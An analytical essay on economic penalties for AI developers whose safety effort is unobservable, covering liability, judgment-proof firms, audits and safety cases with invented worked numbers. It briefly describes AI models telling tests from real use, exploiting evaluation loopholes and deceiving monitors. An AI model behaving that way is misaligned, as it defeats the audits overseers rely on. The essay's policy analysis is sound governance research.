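# Outcome-based and action-based penalties for AI developers whose safety effort cannot be observed

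## Hidden safety effort, rare harm and the two kinds of penalty

A government can penalise a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) for the harm its systems do or for its conduct. An outcome-based penalty applies only when harm occurs, as when a court orders a developer to compensate the victims of an accident. An action-based penalty applies to conduct that an authority has observed, whether or not harm follows, as when a regulator fines a developer for skipping a compulsory test. Economists who study law mostly call these "harm-based" and "act-based" penalties. *Act-Based Sanctions* (Obidzinski, 2016) points out at the outset that the distinction matters only when harm is uncertain. If an act always led to the same harm, a fine for the act and a fine for the harm would fall on the same people.

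There is little consensus about how dangerous advanced AI is, but many AI experts believe the most capable systems could soon cause major catastrophes, according to Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and so has a stake in the subject. A developer could neglect such a danger for decades without causing an accident, and outsiders have trouble telling how much it does to prevent one. Its safety effort is everything it puts into making harm less likely, including money, staff time and the revenue it gives up when it delays a product or keeps one off the market.

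### Why a developer may take too little care

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the usual benchmark. Let x be what a company spends on care, h the harm that an accident would do, and p(x) the probability of the accident, which falls as x rises. The right level of care minimises the total expected cost to everyone, x + p(x)h. A company that bore all of h would choose that level out of self-interest, but one that bore only a tenth of it would minimise x + p(x)h/10 and spend too little.

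The developer does bear some of h. When the victims are its own customers and understand the risk, they pay less for a dangerous product, and Shavell notes that incentives can then be right without any liability. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. Businesses that build on a developer's model incur losses when it is unsafe, so the developer can charge them more for access to a safer one, and competition among those businesses generally raises the developer's spending on safety. But the access fee reflects only losses to paying customers, and not losses to other people, such as a patient whose hospital loses power in an AI-assisted cyberattack.

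Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count catastrophic risk among the losses that shift onto other people, along with smaller ones such as higher electricity bills near data centres. Trout finds little sign of distorted incentives for small, frequent accidents, and expects the worst distortion for catastrophes that harm people who neither buy nor sell the product.

There is some evidence that markets have fallen short, though it is expert judgement rather than measurement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by AI researchers from around the world, says that the field had predicted some prominent incidents of the past year and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone had not been enough to avoid them.

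Competition makes the problem worse. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a release can meet its date. They also worry that a less cautious rival can make much the same safety claims as a careful developer at lower cost. Trout observes that safety research also costs money up front, while much of the benefit spills over to competitors. Brundage and colleagues credit many developers with substantial investment, but that investment may still settle below the level that minimises x + p(x)h.

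Economists call this problem moral hazard. A party takes too little care because others bear part of the loss and cannot see its effort. The problem arises only when both conditions hold, because a developer that bore the whole loss would not need to be watched, and a regulator that could see the developer's effort could demand more. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the standard model, in which a "principal" wants an "agent" to work hard but sees only a result that depends partly on luck. In its worked example, moderate effort produces a middling result half the time and high effort produces one a sixth of the time, so a principal who sees a middling result can suspect moderate effort but cannot be sure of it.

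In AI safety, the principal is a regulator or a court and the agent is the developer. In nearly every year, the principal sees that no disaster happened, but that would be likely under almost any level of effort.

### What a regulator can see

A regulator would have to know how much safety effort a developer is making and how much would be right in order to require the right amount, and it has trouble determining either.

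Regulators see mostly documents and test results. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a safety test, or enough detail to judge whether its conclusions hold more generally or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Test results could mislead even if the company were completely honest. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. A good test score may therefore come from a careful developer, a careless one that got lucky, or a model that behaves well only when tested.

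Older industries face a similar difficulty. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, observes that fire regulations cover things like sprinkler systems, which an inspector can check cheaply, but normally not details such as how much wood a hotel stores in its basement. Checking day-to-day behaviour would take expensive, continuous monitoring. In AI, a published safety plan is relatively easy to check, much like a sprinkler system. It is harder to check whether an engineer follows up a strange result, which may matter more.

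Even if the regulator could watch that engineer, it would still need to know p(x), that is, how much each extra dollar or week of work lowers the risk. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984), regulation fails to reduce risk by the right amount because the regulator lacks knowledge about risk. With AI, even the developers are unsure of p(x), which leaves the regulator even less informed but also weakens the usual presumption that the company knows the risk best.

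An audit is an examination of a developer's practices or models by someone outside the team responsible for them. Brundage and colleagues use the word more strictly, for rigorous work by third parties with deep access to information that the company does not publish. They define four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible. Audits can therefore reveal more about a developer's safety effort, but they do not yet make that effort observable.

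A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer normally writes it and must spell out its reasoning, which critics can then challenge. But the developer also chooses the evidence, even though it has an interest in releasing the product.

### Two questions that sort the penalties

Legal penalties can be classified by whether harm must occur before they apply and, separately, by whether anyone examines the developer's conduct against a standard. This scheme comes from Shavell (2003), *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, in which harm-based and act-based rules can each be strict or fault-based. The law therefore has more than two instruments, and the labels "outcome-based" and "action-based" do not separate them cleanly.

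| Instrument | Must harm occur first? | Does anyone examine conduct? | What the authority must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Yes | No | How large the harm was and who caused it |
| Negligence | Yes | Yes | The same, plus the care the developer took and the care that was reasonable |
| Fine for breaking a rule | No | Yes | Whether the developer broke the rule |
| Charge for expected harm | No | No | How large the harm could be and how probable it is |

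Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. This is a great advantage when effort is hidden, because the court can ignore effort. The law generally reserves this rule for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives, and Shavell describes negligence as the dominant form of liability.

Under negligence, a developer pays for the harm it causes only if it took less than reasonable care. This combines the two kinds of penalty. Like strict liability, negligence applies only after harm occurs, but the court must also judge the developer's conduct, so it has the same difficulty as a regulator in observing safety effort. Shavell notes that some behaviour, such as research and development, is hard to bring within a negligence standard at all. This is a problem for AI, where much of the safety effort is research. A court can find out whether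 a company ran a standard test, but it is much harder to decide whether the company should have funded a particular line of safety research three years earlier.

Regulators can fine a developer for breaking a rule even if no one has been harmed, and Shavell observes that they typically enforce safety, environmental and financial regulation this way. The last column of the table makes this kind of penalty look slightly better than it is. A breach may be easy to spot, but whoever wrote the rule had to judge beforehand which conduct was dangerous. If they judged badly, the result will be well-documented compliance with a rule that targets the wrong conduct.

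The charge for expected harm is the least familiar of the four. The developer pays in advance for the risk it creates, whether or not the harm occurs and whether or not it did anything wrong. In Shavell's illustration, someone whose act has a 10 percent chance of causing $1,000 of harm pays $100 for acting. Trout has proposed something similar for disasters too large for commercial insurers. The government would act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a premium that reflects their risk.

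The taxes that Faivre and Cen survey are related but cruder. They see an advantage in taxation because it can put a price on measurable activities without prescribing technical requirements. But a developer's risk depends on its effort, which nobody can see, and a tax on something easier to measure, such as electricity, gives a developer a reason to use less electricity and no particular reason to take more care. A charge that did reward care would have to estimate each developer's risk, which casts doubt on the "No" in the third column.

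The table omits audits, safety cases and incident reports because they are not penalties. An authority can observe them and base a penalty on them, before or after harm occurs. A regulator might fine a developer for failing an audit. Or the audit might go unused until a disaster, when the developer presents it in a negligence suit as evidence of reasonable care, a use that Brundage and colleagues expect. The table also omits outright prevention. A government can refuse permission to operate a nuclear power plant, and it could do the same with an AI model, but a refusal stops an act instead of making it more expensive.

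### A numerical example

Numbers make these instruments easier to compare. The ones below are invented and are not estimates of the risk from any real system or the finances of any real company.

Each year a developer chooses between low and high safety effort, and high effort costs $200 million more. The only possible accident is a disaster that does $10 trillion of harm, and high effort cuts its yearly chance from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20,000.

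| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of effort per year | $0 | $200 million |
| Chance of disaster per year | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $2 billion | $500 million |
| Total expected cost per year | $2 billion | $700 million |

The last row is Shavell's x + p(x)h. High effort saves $1.5 billion a year in expected harm for $200 million, so it is worth making. The developer knows these odds and cares only about its own expected costs. The regulator cannot see the developer's level of effort and would learn little about it by waiting. Over ten years, a developer has a 99.8 percent chance of causing no disaster if it makes low effort and a 99.95 percent chance if it makes high effort.

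After a disaster the developer could pay at most $1.2 trillion, 12 percent of the harm. It is therefore judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full penalty and the part above its assets deters nothing. The idea goes back to *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), in which a party with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability exactly as it would a $30,000 one.

Whether a company is judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm as well as the size of the company. Trout asked which AI developers could survive a sudden liability of about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but that most of the start-ups probably could not. His figures for the start-ups date from 2025, and Anthropic, for one, is now worth many times what it was then. A harm of $10 trillion would be 500 times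 the sum in Trout's test. Even a company with a stock-market value in the trillions could not count on that value after a catastrophe, because its investors would be trying to sell. Insurance would not make up the difference, because existing policies almost certainly exclude causes such as the failure of critical infrastructure and cap what they pay on any single claim.

In the example, then, a court can take at most $1.2 trillion from the developer, whatever damages it awards. The prospect of losing that much is enough to motivate high effort only if it reaches the incentive threshold, the smallest penalty that makes safety effort cheaper for the developer than neglect.

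## Theory of penalties that fall only when harm occurs

To find the threshold, compare what each level of effort costs the developer. Let c be the yearly cost of high effort, p₀ the yearly chance of disaster under low effort, p₁ the chance under high effort, and D the amount the developer loses after a disaster. Low effort costs it p₀D a year on average, and high effort costs c + p₁D. High effort is at least as cheap when

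D ≥ c / (p₀ − p₁).

In the running example, high effort costs $200 million and cuts the yearly chance of disaster by 0.00015, so the threshold is about $1.33 trillion. The developer can lose only $1.2 trillion, so high effort lowers its expected penalty by at most $180 million a year. That is $20 million less than the effort costs, so the developer chooses low effort, and total expected costs rise by $1.3 billion.

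This assumes that the developer pays after every disaster. If victims can trace the harm and collect damages only half the time, the threshold doubles to $2.67 trillion. The cause of a catastrophe might be hard to establish, for instance if attackers had used several companies' models. Shavell notes that courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it was more than 50 percent likely to have caused the loss. If three developers were equally likely to be responsible, none would pay, and a developer that expected this would have no reason to reduce the risk. Some courts have instead made each defendant pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the loss.

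A harm of $100 billion with a yearly chance of 2 percent under low effort and 0.5 percent under high effort produces the same expected harm as the disaster, $2 billion against $500 million, but the threshold falls to $13.3 billion. The developer could pay for the whole harm, so ordinary liability would motivate it. In both cases the threshold is 13.3 percent of the harm, because high effort costs 13.3 percent of the expected harm it prevents. The disaster is a problem because 13.3 percent of $10 trillion is more than the developer has. This is part of the appeal of charging extra damages for warning shots, which are smaller harms or near misses that reveal a risk of a much larger one.

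The developer acts on the probabilities it believes, which may be wrong. If it thinks both chances of disaster are a tenth of their true size, its threshold is $13.3 trillion. That exceeds the entire harm, so full liability would fail even if the developer could pay.

### Effort that varies by degree

A real developer can adjust its safety effort in small steps, for example by hiring one more safety researcher or delaying a release by another week. It minimises x + p(x)D, where x is its spending on safety, p(x) is the probability of harm and D is the penalty if harm occurs. It therefore stops when another dollar of spending lowers its expected penalty by a dollar. It should stop when another dollar lowers expected harm by a dollar, and these two points are the same only if D equals the whole harm, h.

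Suppose each doubling of safety spending halves the chance of disaster, and spending $500 million a year reduces that chance to 1 in 20,000 per year. If the disaster would cause $10 trillion in harm, $500 million is the right amount to spend. A developer that can lose only $1.2 trillion would spend about $173 million, leaving a yearly chance of about 1 in 6,900. Raising its assets to $1.4 trillion would raise its spending only to $187 million. The same increase would solve the problem completely in the running example, but that result depends on the assumption that there are only two possible levels of effort.

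A great advantage of strict liability with a penalty equal to the harm is that the government does not have to decide whether a month of extra testing prevents more harm than a month spent on security. The developer chooses the cheapest mix of precautions and can change it as knowledge improves.

Strict liability also rewards effort that nobody could document, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which is Shavell's example. It also affects how much risky activity a company undertakes. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for harm that still occurs, so it has no reason to do less of an activity that is dangerous even when done well. Where experts disagree about which precautions work, these are strong reasons to penalise harm rather than conduct.

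A regulator that instead set the smallest sufficient penalty would lose some of this advantage. Dütting and colleagues warn that optimal contracts require exact knowledge of costs and probabilities and are sensitive to small errors in them. A regulator could hardly tell whether high effort cuts the chance of disaster to 1 in 10,000 or to 1 in 20,000, but the threshold in the running example would be $2 trillion in the first case and $1.33 trillion in the second.

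### Very large penalties for harms that often go unpunished

If some harms escape punishment, a penalty equal to the harm is too small. The usual correction is to divide the harm by the probability of detection, so that a company caught half the time pays twice the harm each time it is caught. In the dictionary article *law, public enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) trace this formula to Jeremy Bentham in 1789.

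In 1968, the economist Gary Becker concluded that the fine should be as large as possible and detection correspondingly rare. If an authority doubles the fine and halves the chance of catching offenders, the expected fine stays the same and the authority saves money on inspectors. Polinsky and Shavell explain that this argument assumes offenders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average loss. If offenders dislike risk, the best fine may be well below the maximum.

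Both arguments also work only if the offender can pay. If half of all disasters in the running example never led to a lawsuit, Bentham's formula would give a penalty of $20 trillion, about 17 times what the developer has. Becker's maximum fine would be the developer's entire assets, which are already too small. Becker's reason for making punishment rare, that the authority saves money by catching fewer offenders, does not apply either, because disasters in the example are rare whatever the authority spends.

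A maximum fine also removes what Polinsky and Shavell call marginal deterrence, the incentive to choose a less harmful act over a more harmful one. If a developer would lose everything after a $1.2 trillion accident, it has no financial reason to stop the accident from growing into a $10 trillion one.

In the 1970s, James Mirrlees, who later gave the Nobel lecture *Information and Incentives* (1996), made a different argument for extreme and rare punishment. It depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one level of effort than under another. Suppose that results follow a bell curve and that high effort raises the average by one standard deviation. A result three standard deviations below the low-effort average is then 33 times likelier under low effort than under high effort, and a result five below is about 245 times likelier. An employer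 could punish only the very worst results, but very severely. A hard-working employee would almost never be punished, and the employer could get as close as it liked to the outcome it would achieve by observing effort directly.

The argument requires that likelihood ratios grow without limit as results get worse, and that punishments can also grow without limit. The running example meets neither condition. Its worst result, the disaster, is only four times as likely under low effort, and the punishment cannot exceed $1.2 trillion.

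### Developers that cannot pay

Economists have used "judgment-proof" loosely to describe both injurers who are never caught and those who cannot pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose separating the two groups. The remedies differ because a larger penalty can make up for a low chance of being caught but has no effect on a company that has already lost everything.

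In his 1986 model, Shavell found that injurers under strict liability take no care if their assets are small enough. Above that level, their care rises with their assets. Limited assets also encourage companies to take up activities that they should avoid. In the running example, a developer making low effort expects to lose $240 million a year to disasters, although the expected harm is $2 billion. The developer would therefore gain from running a product that earned $500 million a year, but the product would cost society at least $700 million even with high effort.

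Shavell also found that negligence induces care at lower asset levels than strict liability does. Under strict liability, care only makes a payment less likely, but under negligence it removes liability altogether. In the running example, a developer that makes high effort would spend $200 million on it and owe nothing after a disaster, so the threshold is c/p₀, or $1 trillion. The developer has more than that at stake, so it would choose high effort.

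This result depends on a court that can reliably recognise low effort. If the court did so in only four cases out of five, the threshold would be $1.25 trillion and the developer would go back to low effort. Economists also disagree about the general ranking of the two rules. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) finds that judgment-proof injurers take more care under strict liability when care costs money.

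One objection to Shavell's main result also concerns the money spent on care. He assumed that care uses up effort but not assets. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that when care costs money, an injurer who might go bankrupt can take too much care as well as too little. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, give a simple derivation. A company that would lose everything in an accident would lose any dollar it hadn't spent on safety. If the chance of an accident is p, the expected cost to the company of spending that dollar is therefore only 1 − p dollars. When accidents are common, this discount can outweigh the effect of limited assets.

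The discount is tiny for rare disasters. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 5,000, a dollar spent on safety still costs the developer 99.98 cents. In the running example, Beard's effect lowers the $1.33 trillion threshold by about $67 million.

Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, reject Beard's conclusion for another reason, at least for companies financed entirely by shareholders. Such a company would pay out spare cash as dividends rather than leave it where accident victims could take it, and then each dollar spent on safety would cost shareholders a full dollar again.

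Some researchers think companies treat the inability to pay as an opportunity. Their main illustration is the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills. Some shippers prepared to divide their fleets into companies that owned one ship each. A Texas oil trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and to bear the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel. The share of ocean-going tankers trading in the United States that were owned by single-ship companies rose from 29.6 percent in 1980 to 45.5 percent in 1991. Most of that period came before the Act, so the figures don't show how much of the rise it caused. But they make it hard to assume that a company's assets are fixed, as in the simple threshold calculation. An AI developer could likewise put its riskiest work into a subsidiary with little money.

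### Insurance, minimum assets and wider liability

One remedy is to require companies to insure against the harm they might cause. This works well if the insurer can observe how much care a company takes. In the running example, a policy covering the full $10 trillion would cost $2 billion a year under low effort and $500 million under high effort, before the insurer's expenses. The developer would therefore spend the $200 million that high effort requires to save $1.5 billion in premiums.

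If the insurer cannot observe care, the premium is the same whether or not the company takes care, and Shavell shows that a fully insured company would take none. Even partial insurance can lead people to stop taking care, as he explains in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem* (Shavell, 2005). In his example, a person has assets of 50 and could cause a harm of 100. Care costs 2.49 and cuts the chance of harm from 15 to 10 percent, so it is worthwhile only for someone with more than 49.8 to lose, and this person takes care. A rule that requires enough insurance to keep poorer people out of the activity also makes this person buy some. After paying the premium, the person has at most about 46 left to lose and stops taking care.

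Compulsory insurance therefore moves the problem of hidden effort from the regulator to the insurer. An insurer may be better at monitoring, and it has its own money at risk. But in the running example, commercial insurance would be too small to matter. If a developer with $1.2 trillion bought $20 billion of cover, roughly the most that Trout thought commercial insurers could provide, at most $1.22 trillion would be at stake, still below the threshold.

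A government could instead admit only companies with some minimum level of assets, or demand a bond in advance. Unlike insurance, an asset requirement does not weaken the incentive to take care for companies that meet it, but it excludes companies indiscriminately. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars in losses but has expected losses of only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude some owners who would willingly pay $100,000 to cover the expected losses and might take fairly good care.

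For this reason, the best requirement in Shavell's 2005 model is always below the full harm. He adds that companies can raise more capital, which reduces the cost of a strict requirement. A requirement of $1.33 trillion would still exclude the developer in the running example and almost every other company in the world.

The law can also extend liability to another party with money, such as a parent company, a lender or a business partner. In the running example, a partner with another $134 billion at stake would bring the total just above the threshold. The partner would then have a reason to insist on high effort, but could do so only if it could observe or control that effort.

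A lender that cannot see effort will charge more for its loans. According to research that Shavell summarises, this can reduce care because it leaves the borrower with less to lose. Partners may also reduce their own capital to limit their exposure. Several economists have therefore concluded that making the partner liable for only part of the harm can be better than full liability.

The threat of prison does not depend on a person's assets. Shavell notes that it might motivate people when the threat of losing their assets would not, although imprisonment is expensive for society. He also discusses direct safety regulation, which is an action-based remedy.

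### Whom to fine inside a company

Some parties within a company may have much more money than others. Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, models an owner who hires a contractor (or an employee) to prevent accidents. First, the regulator announces a total fine, which cannot exceed the harm, and how the owner and the contractor will share it. The owner then offers the contractor one payment if there is no accident and a different one, usually a deduction, if there is. The contractor then chooses a level of effort that neither the owner nor the regulator can see. If an accident happens, the regulator collects first from whatever the contractor turns out to have.

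Older theory held that the division of the fine between the owner and the contractor did not matter. If the regulator moved $1 million of the fine from the owner to the contractor, the contractor would demand $1 million more from the owner after an accident, and their private contract would cancel the change. But this "equivalence principle" assumes that the contract always leaves the contractor able to pay. Pommey drops this assumption because a regulator usually cannot see the contract, and the owner benefits if the contractor defaults on the fine.

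Suppose the total fine is $100 million and the contractor's share is half. If the contractor is equally likely to have nothing or enough to pay its share, the regulator would collect, on average, $25 million from it and $50 million from the owner. The company as a whole faces an expected fine of only $75 million when an accident happens, so it has less reason to prevent one.

In Pommey's model, the contractor's effort never rises as its share of the fine grows, and over most of the range it falls. A regulator that wants as few accidents as possible should therefore charge the owner for the full harm and the contractor nothing. Effort still falls short of the ideal because the owner can punish the contractor only up to the contractor's means. The owner must motivate any further effort with extra pay, and it accepts a higher risk of accident to save some of that pay.

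This recommendation has limits, most of which Pommey points out. If the expected fine exceeds profits, the owner may shut down, and a regulator that wants production to continue must then lower the expected fine. The result also depends on the owner having most of the bargaining power. If the contractor has most of it, charging the owner the whole fine can lead to too much care, unless the contract is allowed to reward the contractor even after an accident. An owner may also be unable to pay a very large fine, like the developer in the running example. Collecting from the contractor as well may then help. Fining a parent company instead of its poorly funded subsidiary would stop the parent from using the subsidiary to avoid the penalty, but the parent could still be unable to pay.

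Pommey's second model has two partners, each of whom affects safety and may be unable to pay a fine. If the regulator puts nearly the whole fine on one partner, the two can agree that the other will keep the profits after an accident, out of the regulator's reach. The regulator therefore does best to divide the fine almost equally, with somewhat more for the richer partner. If effort is equally burdensome for both, the first partner's share should be one half plus an adjustment, which is the first partner's expected assets minus the second's, all divided by twice the harm. With a harm of 100 and expected assets of 40 and 20, the shares are 60 and 40 percent.

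### What harm-free years reveal

A regulator can learn little about a developer's effort from a record without disasters. In the running example, the probability of a year without disaster is 0.99995 under high effort and 0.9998 under low effort, so one such year favours high effort by a likelihood ratio of only 1.00015 to 1. Ten such years bring the ratio to about 1.0015 to 1, and reaching 3 to 1 takes about 7,300. At that ratio, a regulator who began with even odds would be 75 percent confident that the developer was making high effort.

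A single disaster gives a ratio of 4 to 1 in favour of low effort, which would take about 9,200 harm-free years to cancel. That ratio is far from proof, because if half of all developers made high effort, one disaster in five would still happen to a high-effort developer. For the $100 billion harm, which has a yearly probability of 2 percent under low effort and 0.5 percent under high effort, about 72 harm-free years are enough for a ratio of 3 to 1 in favour of high effort. That is still longer than most companies could wait to build a reputation.

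Strict liability does not require the regulator to learn anything from years without harm, because the developer knows its own effort and can respond to a penalty it has never paid. But the regulator cannot tell from a clean record whether the threat of a penalty is working, and an insurer cannot use that record to set a premium that rewards care.

Rewarding the developer for harm-free years would avoid the problem of its limited assets, but would be too expensive. High effort raises the chance of a harm-free year by only 0.00015, so the reward would have to be $1.33 trillion, the same size as the penalty. The government would have to pay this reward almost every year, whereas the developer would almost never owe the penalty. *Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments* similarly finds that incentives for people in "guardian" roles, where monitoring mainly picks up bad news, work best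 when they consist mostly of severe punishment for failure.

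## Theory of penalties based on audits, safety cases and reports

An audit can give a regulator evidence about safety effort in a year when nothing goes wrong. But auditors make mistakes, so a regulator that fines developers for failing audits will sometimes fine a careful developer or fail to fine a careless one.

Let q₀ be the chance that a yearly audit flags a developer making low effort, q₁ the chance that it flags one making high effort, and F the fine for a flag. The threshold has the same form as the one for disasters, with c again the yearly cost of high effort:

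F ≥ c / (q₀ − q₁).

Suppose auditors flag 70 percent of low-effort developers and 10 percent of high-effort ones. In the running example, where high effort costs $200 million a year, the smallest fine that would induce high effort is $333 million, about 0.03 percent of what the developer could lose. A penalty that applied only after a disaster would have to reach $1.33 trillion.

The formula includes neither the size nor the probability of the harm. A fine for failing an audit can therefore work on a developer that could never pay for a catastrophe, but it can also motivate effort that costs more than the harm it prevents. If the disaster were ten times rarer at both levels of effort, the $333 million fine would still induce high effort, even though that effort would cost $200 million and prevent only $150 million of expected harm a year.

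*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) derives an equivalent condition for people deciding whether to commit a harmful act. In its model, the authority examines only some people, and deterrence depends on the product of the penalty, the chance of an examination and the gap between the two flag rates. A regulator that audited each developer in a random third of years would therefore need a fine of $1 billion.

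### Flags, passes and false alarms

The gap between the flag rates for low-effort and high-effort developers depends on the auditor. For example, an auditor anxious to keep its clients might flag only 20 percent of low-effort developers and mistakenly flag 10 percent of high-effort ones.

| | Rigorous auditor | Compliant auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging low effort | 70% | 20% |
| Chance of flagging high effort | 10% | 10% |
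| Smallest sufficient fine | $333 million | $2 billion |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag, favouring low effort | 7 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass, favouring high effort | 3 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Careful developer's expected fines per year | $33 million | $200 million |

One pass from the rigorous auditor is as strong a sign of high effort as about 7,300 years without a disaster. One flag from that auditor is stronger evidence of low effort than a disaster, which is only four times as likely under low effort as under high effort. Further audits add evidence only to the extent that they can go wrong in different ways. Two auditors who run the same test on a model that recognises the test will probably make the same mistake.

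False flags from the rigorous auditor add $33 million a year to the $200 million that a careful developer already spends. Those from the compliant auditor double the cost of being careful, which might lead some developers to abandon a worthwhile product. The regulator could return the average amount to every developer as a flat payment. This would not change the incentive to be careful, because the payment would not depend on effort.

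False flags also create a political difficulty. If only one developer in ten makes low effort, 56 percent of the developers that the rigorous auditor flags will be careful ones. If the fine works perfectly, every developer is careful and every flag is a mistake. A court that reviewed the fines one by one might start waiving them, and developers that expected this would have less reason to be careful.

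### Which evidence belongs in a penalty scheme

A regulator could base a penalty on almost anything it observes, including test results, staff numbers or the tone of a company's announcements. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) gives a criterion for choosing. In its model, an employer sees an outcome x, which depends on a worker's effort a and on luck, and can also see another signal y. The signal has no value if the joint probability of x and y can be written as g(x, y) × h(x, a), because only h depends on effort, so y adds no evidence about effort beyond what x provides. Otherwise the signal has value, however noisy it is, provided that it costs nothing to obtain and use.

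Economists' informativeness principle is that a penalty should depend on a signal if and only if the signal adds information about the developer's effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes this as widely believed to be the most robust result in the theory of moral hazard. The principle favours audits, because how often they flag a developer depends on its effort, while the absence of a disaster reveals almost nothing about it. A pledge to put safety first, however reassuring, should not affect the penalty if careful and careless developers are equally likely to publish one.

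Holmstrom assumes that the worker dislikes risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that an employer gains nothing from monitoring a risk-neutral worker, because such a worker can bear the whole result, good or bad. The developer in the running example is also risk-neutral, but it cannot bear a loss of $10 trillion, so auditing still helps.

Limited assets restrict the principle in another way. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, point out that an employer cannot use bad news about a worker it already pays nothing. If a manager will get nothing after a catastrophe anyway, finding out whether the manager was lazy or unlucky adds no incentive. They conclude that monitoring is more valuable after moderate results than after extreme ones.

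In the running example, holding the developer liable for $1.2 trillion after every disaster gives it an incentive worth $180 million a year. If a court spared developers that had passed the rigorous audit, the incentive would fall to $162 million. A disaster is four times as likely under low effort as under high effort, while a pass is only three times as likely under high effort as under low effort, so the two together still point to low effort. Sparing the developer would strengthen its incentive only if the favourable finding were more than four times as likely under high effort as under low effort, which is a demanding standard for an investigation of hidden effort.

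Holmstrom also considers saving money by checking only after a bad result, or only at random. A threat to check after bad results adds little if they come once in thousands of years. Random checks, like the audits in one year out of three, remain useful.

### What a safety case contains and who must prove what

A safety case has a claim, an argument and evidence. Suppose a developer claims that its new model will not enable a novice to shut down a power grid. The argument might break that claim into smaller ones: the model cannot find the necessary flaws in control systems, and if it could, the developer's filters would block the request. The evidence might include test scores, records of attempts to defeat the filters and logs from earlier models.

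Requiring a safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer. A regulator that fines a developer for breaking a rule normally has to prove the breach, so gaps in the evidence help the developer. Under a safety case requirement, the developer, which has the most information, must present the evidence that justifies its release, and any gaps count against it.

But the shift can be expensive for careful developers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers find 50 percent of low-effort safety cases clearly deficient, 40 percent inconclusive and 10 percent convincing. For high-effort safety cases, the shares are 5, 35 and 60 percent. If the regulator fines only the clearly deficient cases, the threshold is $444 million and a careful developer expects to pay $22 million a year. If it also fines the inconclusive ones, the threshold falls to $400 million, but the careful developer's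 expected fines rise to $160 million. Careful developers produce inconclusive cases almost as often as careless ones do, so fining those cases achieves little.

Developers can choose whether to let auditors in. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company denies access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a careless developer could avoid being flagged by withholding the evidence against it.

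### Which parts an outsider can check

Any competent reader of a safety case can check whether the conclusion follows from the supporting claims. Checking the evidence for those claims requires access to the company, for instance to confirm that it released the same model it tested. Finding a danger that nobody thought to include is harder still, and access alone is not enough to do it.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much of this an auditor can do. Their cost estimates are loose, as they acknowledge.

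| Level | Time and access | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually weeks; queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months; partial access to the model's workings, safety cases, logs, staff interviews | Negligence; selective use of favourable test results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
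| 3 | Years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

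A penalty for low effort has to detect negligence, which first appears in the second row of the table. An auditor at level 1 mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them, so it may flag careful and careless developers at similar rates. At level 2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, compares decision records with written policy, and verifies most or all of the safety case. The main obstacles are access and skilled staff, and some of the methods for levels 3 and 4 do not exist yet. Money is a smaller obstacle, since even the most expensive audit would cost a small fraction of the $200 million that high effort costs in the running example.

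These descriptions are qualitative, but the formula for the fine needs numbers. A regulator could estimate q₀ by planting known defects in a practice audit and counting how many the auditors find, but defects that a developer hides would probably be harder to find.

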